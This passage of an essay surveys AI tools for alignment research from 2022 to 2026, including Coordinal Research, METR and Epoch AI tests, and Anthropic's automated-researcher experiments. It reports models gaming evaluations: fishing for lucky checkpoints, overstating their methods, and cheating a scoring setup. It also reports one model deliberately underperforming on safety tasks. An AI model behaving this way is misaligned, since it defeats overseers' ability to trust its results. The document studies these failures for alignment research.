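Two years later, Jacques Thibodeau reported that someone on OpenAI's alignment team had used the dataset. As far as he knew, Anthropic had used it to test models, and it also supplied the text for Stampy, a question-and-answer project on AI safety. In 2024, commenters under *LLMs for alignment research* described an AI safety chatbot that looked up forum posts and arXiv papers before answering. Several survey respondents had asked for something similar, though one of the chatbot's developers expected it at first to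 help more with finding existing knowledge than with brainstorming.

### From research assistant to company

By mid-2024 Thibodeau was building an "Alignment Research Assistant" inside VS Code, a program for writing software. In an earlier grant proposal he had aimed to make alignment research 10 to 100 times more productive in the last year before AI became dangerous enough to threaten human survival. Many of the planned features match what people had said in 2022:

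| Complaint or request in 2022 | Planned feature in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Too much to read | A newsletter with findings relevant to each researcher's open questions |
| Hard to find related work | A bot that suggests papers, posts and code for a project proposal |
| Hard to run programs on several graphics processors | A library of ready-made code for this and other common tasks |
| Too little feedback | A model that reads the current project and makes suggestions in a side chat |

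Working inside VS Code suited people who write code all day better than it suited conceptual researchers, since most of the writing tools people named in 2022 were for documents and notes.

Thibodeau and Apart Research held a hackathon on 26–28 July 2024 to build such tools, with $2,000 in prizes. He listed problems for participants to work on, including turning a one-day experiment into a full study with several models and datasets, and steering researchers towards better projects. He also wrote that many alignment researchers used language models less than they would like, because good prompts took time to write and the models had too little information about the researchers' projects.

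In 2025 Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, a machine-learning engineer, founded Coordinal Research to build both kinds of tool the survey team had wanted. One product, Seed, would help a researcher refine an idea, connect it to open questions and produce a project plan with starter code. The other would do the research itself. A researcher would type something like "replicate this result with this change", and the system would set up a computer, write the code, run the experiments and return a report and a record of its work.

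The founders raised $125,000 and split up in October 2025. Mehta carried on, for a while with another co-founder, and made a final, partly successful push in early 2026. On RE-Bench, a set of seven engineering problems from machine-learning research, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, using about $30,000 of computing. A score of 1 matches a reference solution. The system scored well above 1 on only three of the seven tasks, so a few very high scores must account for much of the average. The tasks were also general machine-learning problems, so the results gave little evidence about whether the system would help alignment more than anything else.

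Mehta showed the app to a friend, who couldn't work out how to use it. A large funder, Coefficient Giving, then rejected a $1 million budget because the team had too little research experience, and Mehta wound the project down.

Mehta gave several reasons for the failure. Leading AI companies built similar tools faster, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made an early version of Coordinal's system redundant. More than half of the seed money went to computing and contractors, and the rest couldn't cover two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Mehta was also doing three jobs at once, built mostly for personal use, and rarely showed anyone the results.

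The competition seems the most important of these, and Riggs had predicted it in 2022. More money and earlier user tests would probably have produced a better app, but newer models soon matched Coordinal's RE-Bench results anyway. Coordinal had prepared early, as the survey team recommended, but much of what it built became obsolete when better models came out.

### Coding and mathematics

AI has come closest to meeting the wish for help with coding. In 2024, models already helped Demski far more with code than with alignment ideas.

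Models have kept improving at research coding. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The speedup over working without AI would presumably be larger.

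Agents can also do the engineering for a whole project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model credits. The agents debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They got past every technical obstacle but one, a software bug that the researchers fixed. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. An agent could now do much of the coding and debugging that programmers spent their days on in 2022.

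AI can also prove hard theorems, and by late 2026 it had settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. But the respondent who wanted a mathematics specialist also wanted it to turn intuitive ideas into mathematics and propose conjectures. Famous open problems are already stated precisely, but a researcher who is still trying to define "goal" or "agent" has no precise statement to prove, which was Wentworth's objection to theorem provers. A fast prover should still help, because the researcher could try out more definitions and discard the ones that lead nowhere.

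### Ideas and feedback

Kirgis and colleagues' agents did much worse at the research than at the engineering. The researchers who wrote the two original papers graded the agents' versions like conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started well, with thorough literature reviews and hypotheses much like those in the original papers. They then gave up on these hypotheses after weak tests on small datasets, some of which they had made by hand. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

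So the agents could think of reasonable ideas but were bad at judging whether an idea had received a fair test. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test with a clearer target (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training method, then compared their results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

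Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck, a practice Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the methods sound newer and more useful than they were. This is close to the "Clever Arguer" that one survey respondent feared. A researcher who delegates work to such a model has to check all of it, which uses up some of the time saved.

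Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still didn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea remains a bottleneck. I think this is consistent with the success of Kirgis and colleagues' agents at engineering, because agents can reliably get an experiment to run, but getting a new method to work takes many small judgements about what went wrong.

AI can now give detailed critical feedback on a draft. Kirgis and colleagues had an AI reviewer read each version of the agents' papers, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it mixed the serious ones with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A human author would probably make better use of this feedback.

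Respondents also wanted to know whether an idea was good. Both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment didn't test whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. Another AI review tool recommended accepting early drafts of the same papers.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best results for automated alignment research come from two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026. The first, in April, was about how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can study this by having a weak model train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the question is how much of its own ability the strong model shows after learning from a worse teacher. The measure is the "performance gap recovered":

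$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{strong model's best possible score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the strong model could reach 80%, and it actually reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments, submit methods for scoring and share findings on a forum. After five days they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had 800 hours of working time, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have 112.

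The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it made no statistically significant difference. Anthropic tested only one idea this way and says its scoring was simple, so the result doesn't rule out better ones later. Some agents cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer without using the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

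Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the 2022 survey, worked on the second experiment with Chen and Wen. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes how agents looked for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and saw the scores.

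The researchers scored a method on each test by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so that an agent couldn't succeed by improving only some of them. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

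For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't try out and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people then refine them.

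The fixes probably also made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten of the final methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. If these changes were just noise, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. All ten methods still passed the check for side effects, because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

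In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This trial is closer to how a company would use automated researchers, although the score covers only the same ten behaviours.

### Choosing the problem

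People chose the problem in all of these experiments. Anthropic picked the first problem because it had a single, objective measure of success, which it says most alignment problems lack. The results show that agents can find good methods once someone has decided what to measure, but they are little evidence of whether agents could make that decision.

When Chen and colleagues had agents improve the score on only one test, the resulting method didn't work beyond that test, so a person had to know that several different tests were needed and choose ones that captured the behaviour. There is no test for a danger that nobody has noticed yet. Designers can also test for something easier than what they care about, the "substitution hazard" that one survey respondent mentioned, and an agent that works only towards a score can't detect this mistake.

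Researchers often say that AI lacks "taste", a sense of which ideas will work. Anthropic offers a partial counterargument, that agents may not need much taste if they can test hundreds of ideas cheaply. This is convincing when a score can identify the good ideas, but otherwise a person has to read them all.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls problems with an easily checked numerical result "number-go-up tasks" and wants alignment researchers to build a large benchmark of them. People would still decide which numbers are worth improving, but they would have more time for that. Such a benchmark could also show when a model is underperforming on purpose. According to frmsaul, OpenAI has already caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks, which would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on a model for alignment work.

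### A new survey

In 2026 Fabian Degen, who helped build version 3.0 of the interpretability library TransformerLens, began a new survey of AI safety researchers. Degen cites the 2022 survey as similar, but notes that it focused on language-model tools and that the field has changed a lot since. The new survey covers needs for open-source software of any kind, including code that researchers keep rewriting, features missing from existing tools, and experiments they can't run for lack of a suitable tool.

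Degen wants to give the list to newcomers, who often struggle to find a mentor and don't know what would be useful to build. Wentworth's objection that inexperienced people build the wrong things applies to this plan. Degen accepts that newcomers may build a tool badly, but thinks they will do better with an idea requested by experienced researchers than with one of their own. Degen also expects many answers to be requests for new features in existing libraries, whose maintainers can check the quality of the work. The survey was due to close on 1 September 2026, and Degen planned to publish the list on LessWrong afterwards, with each request labelled by the field and seniority of the people who made it.
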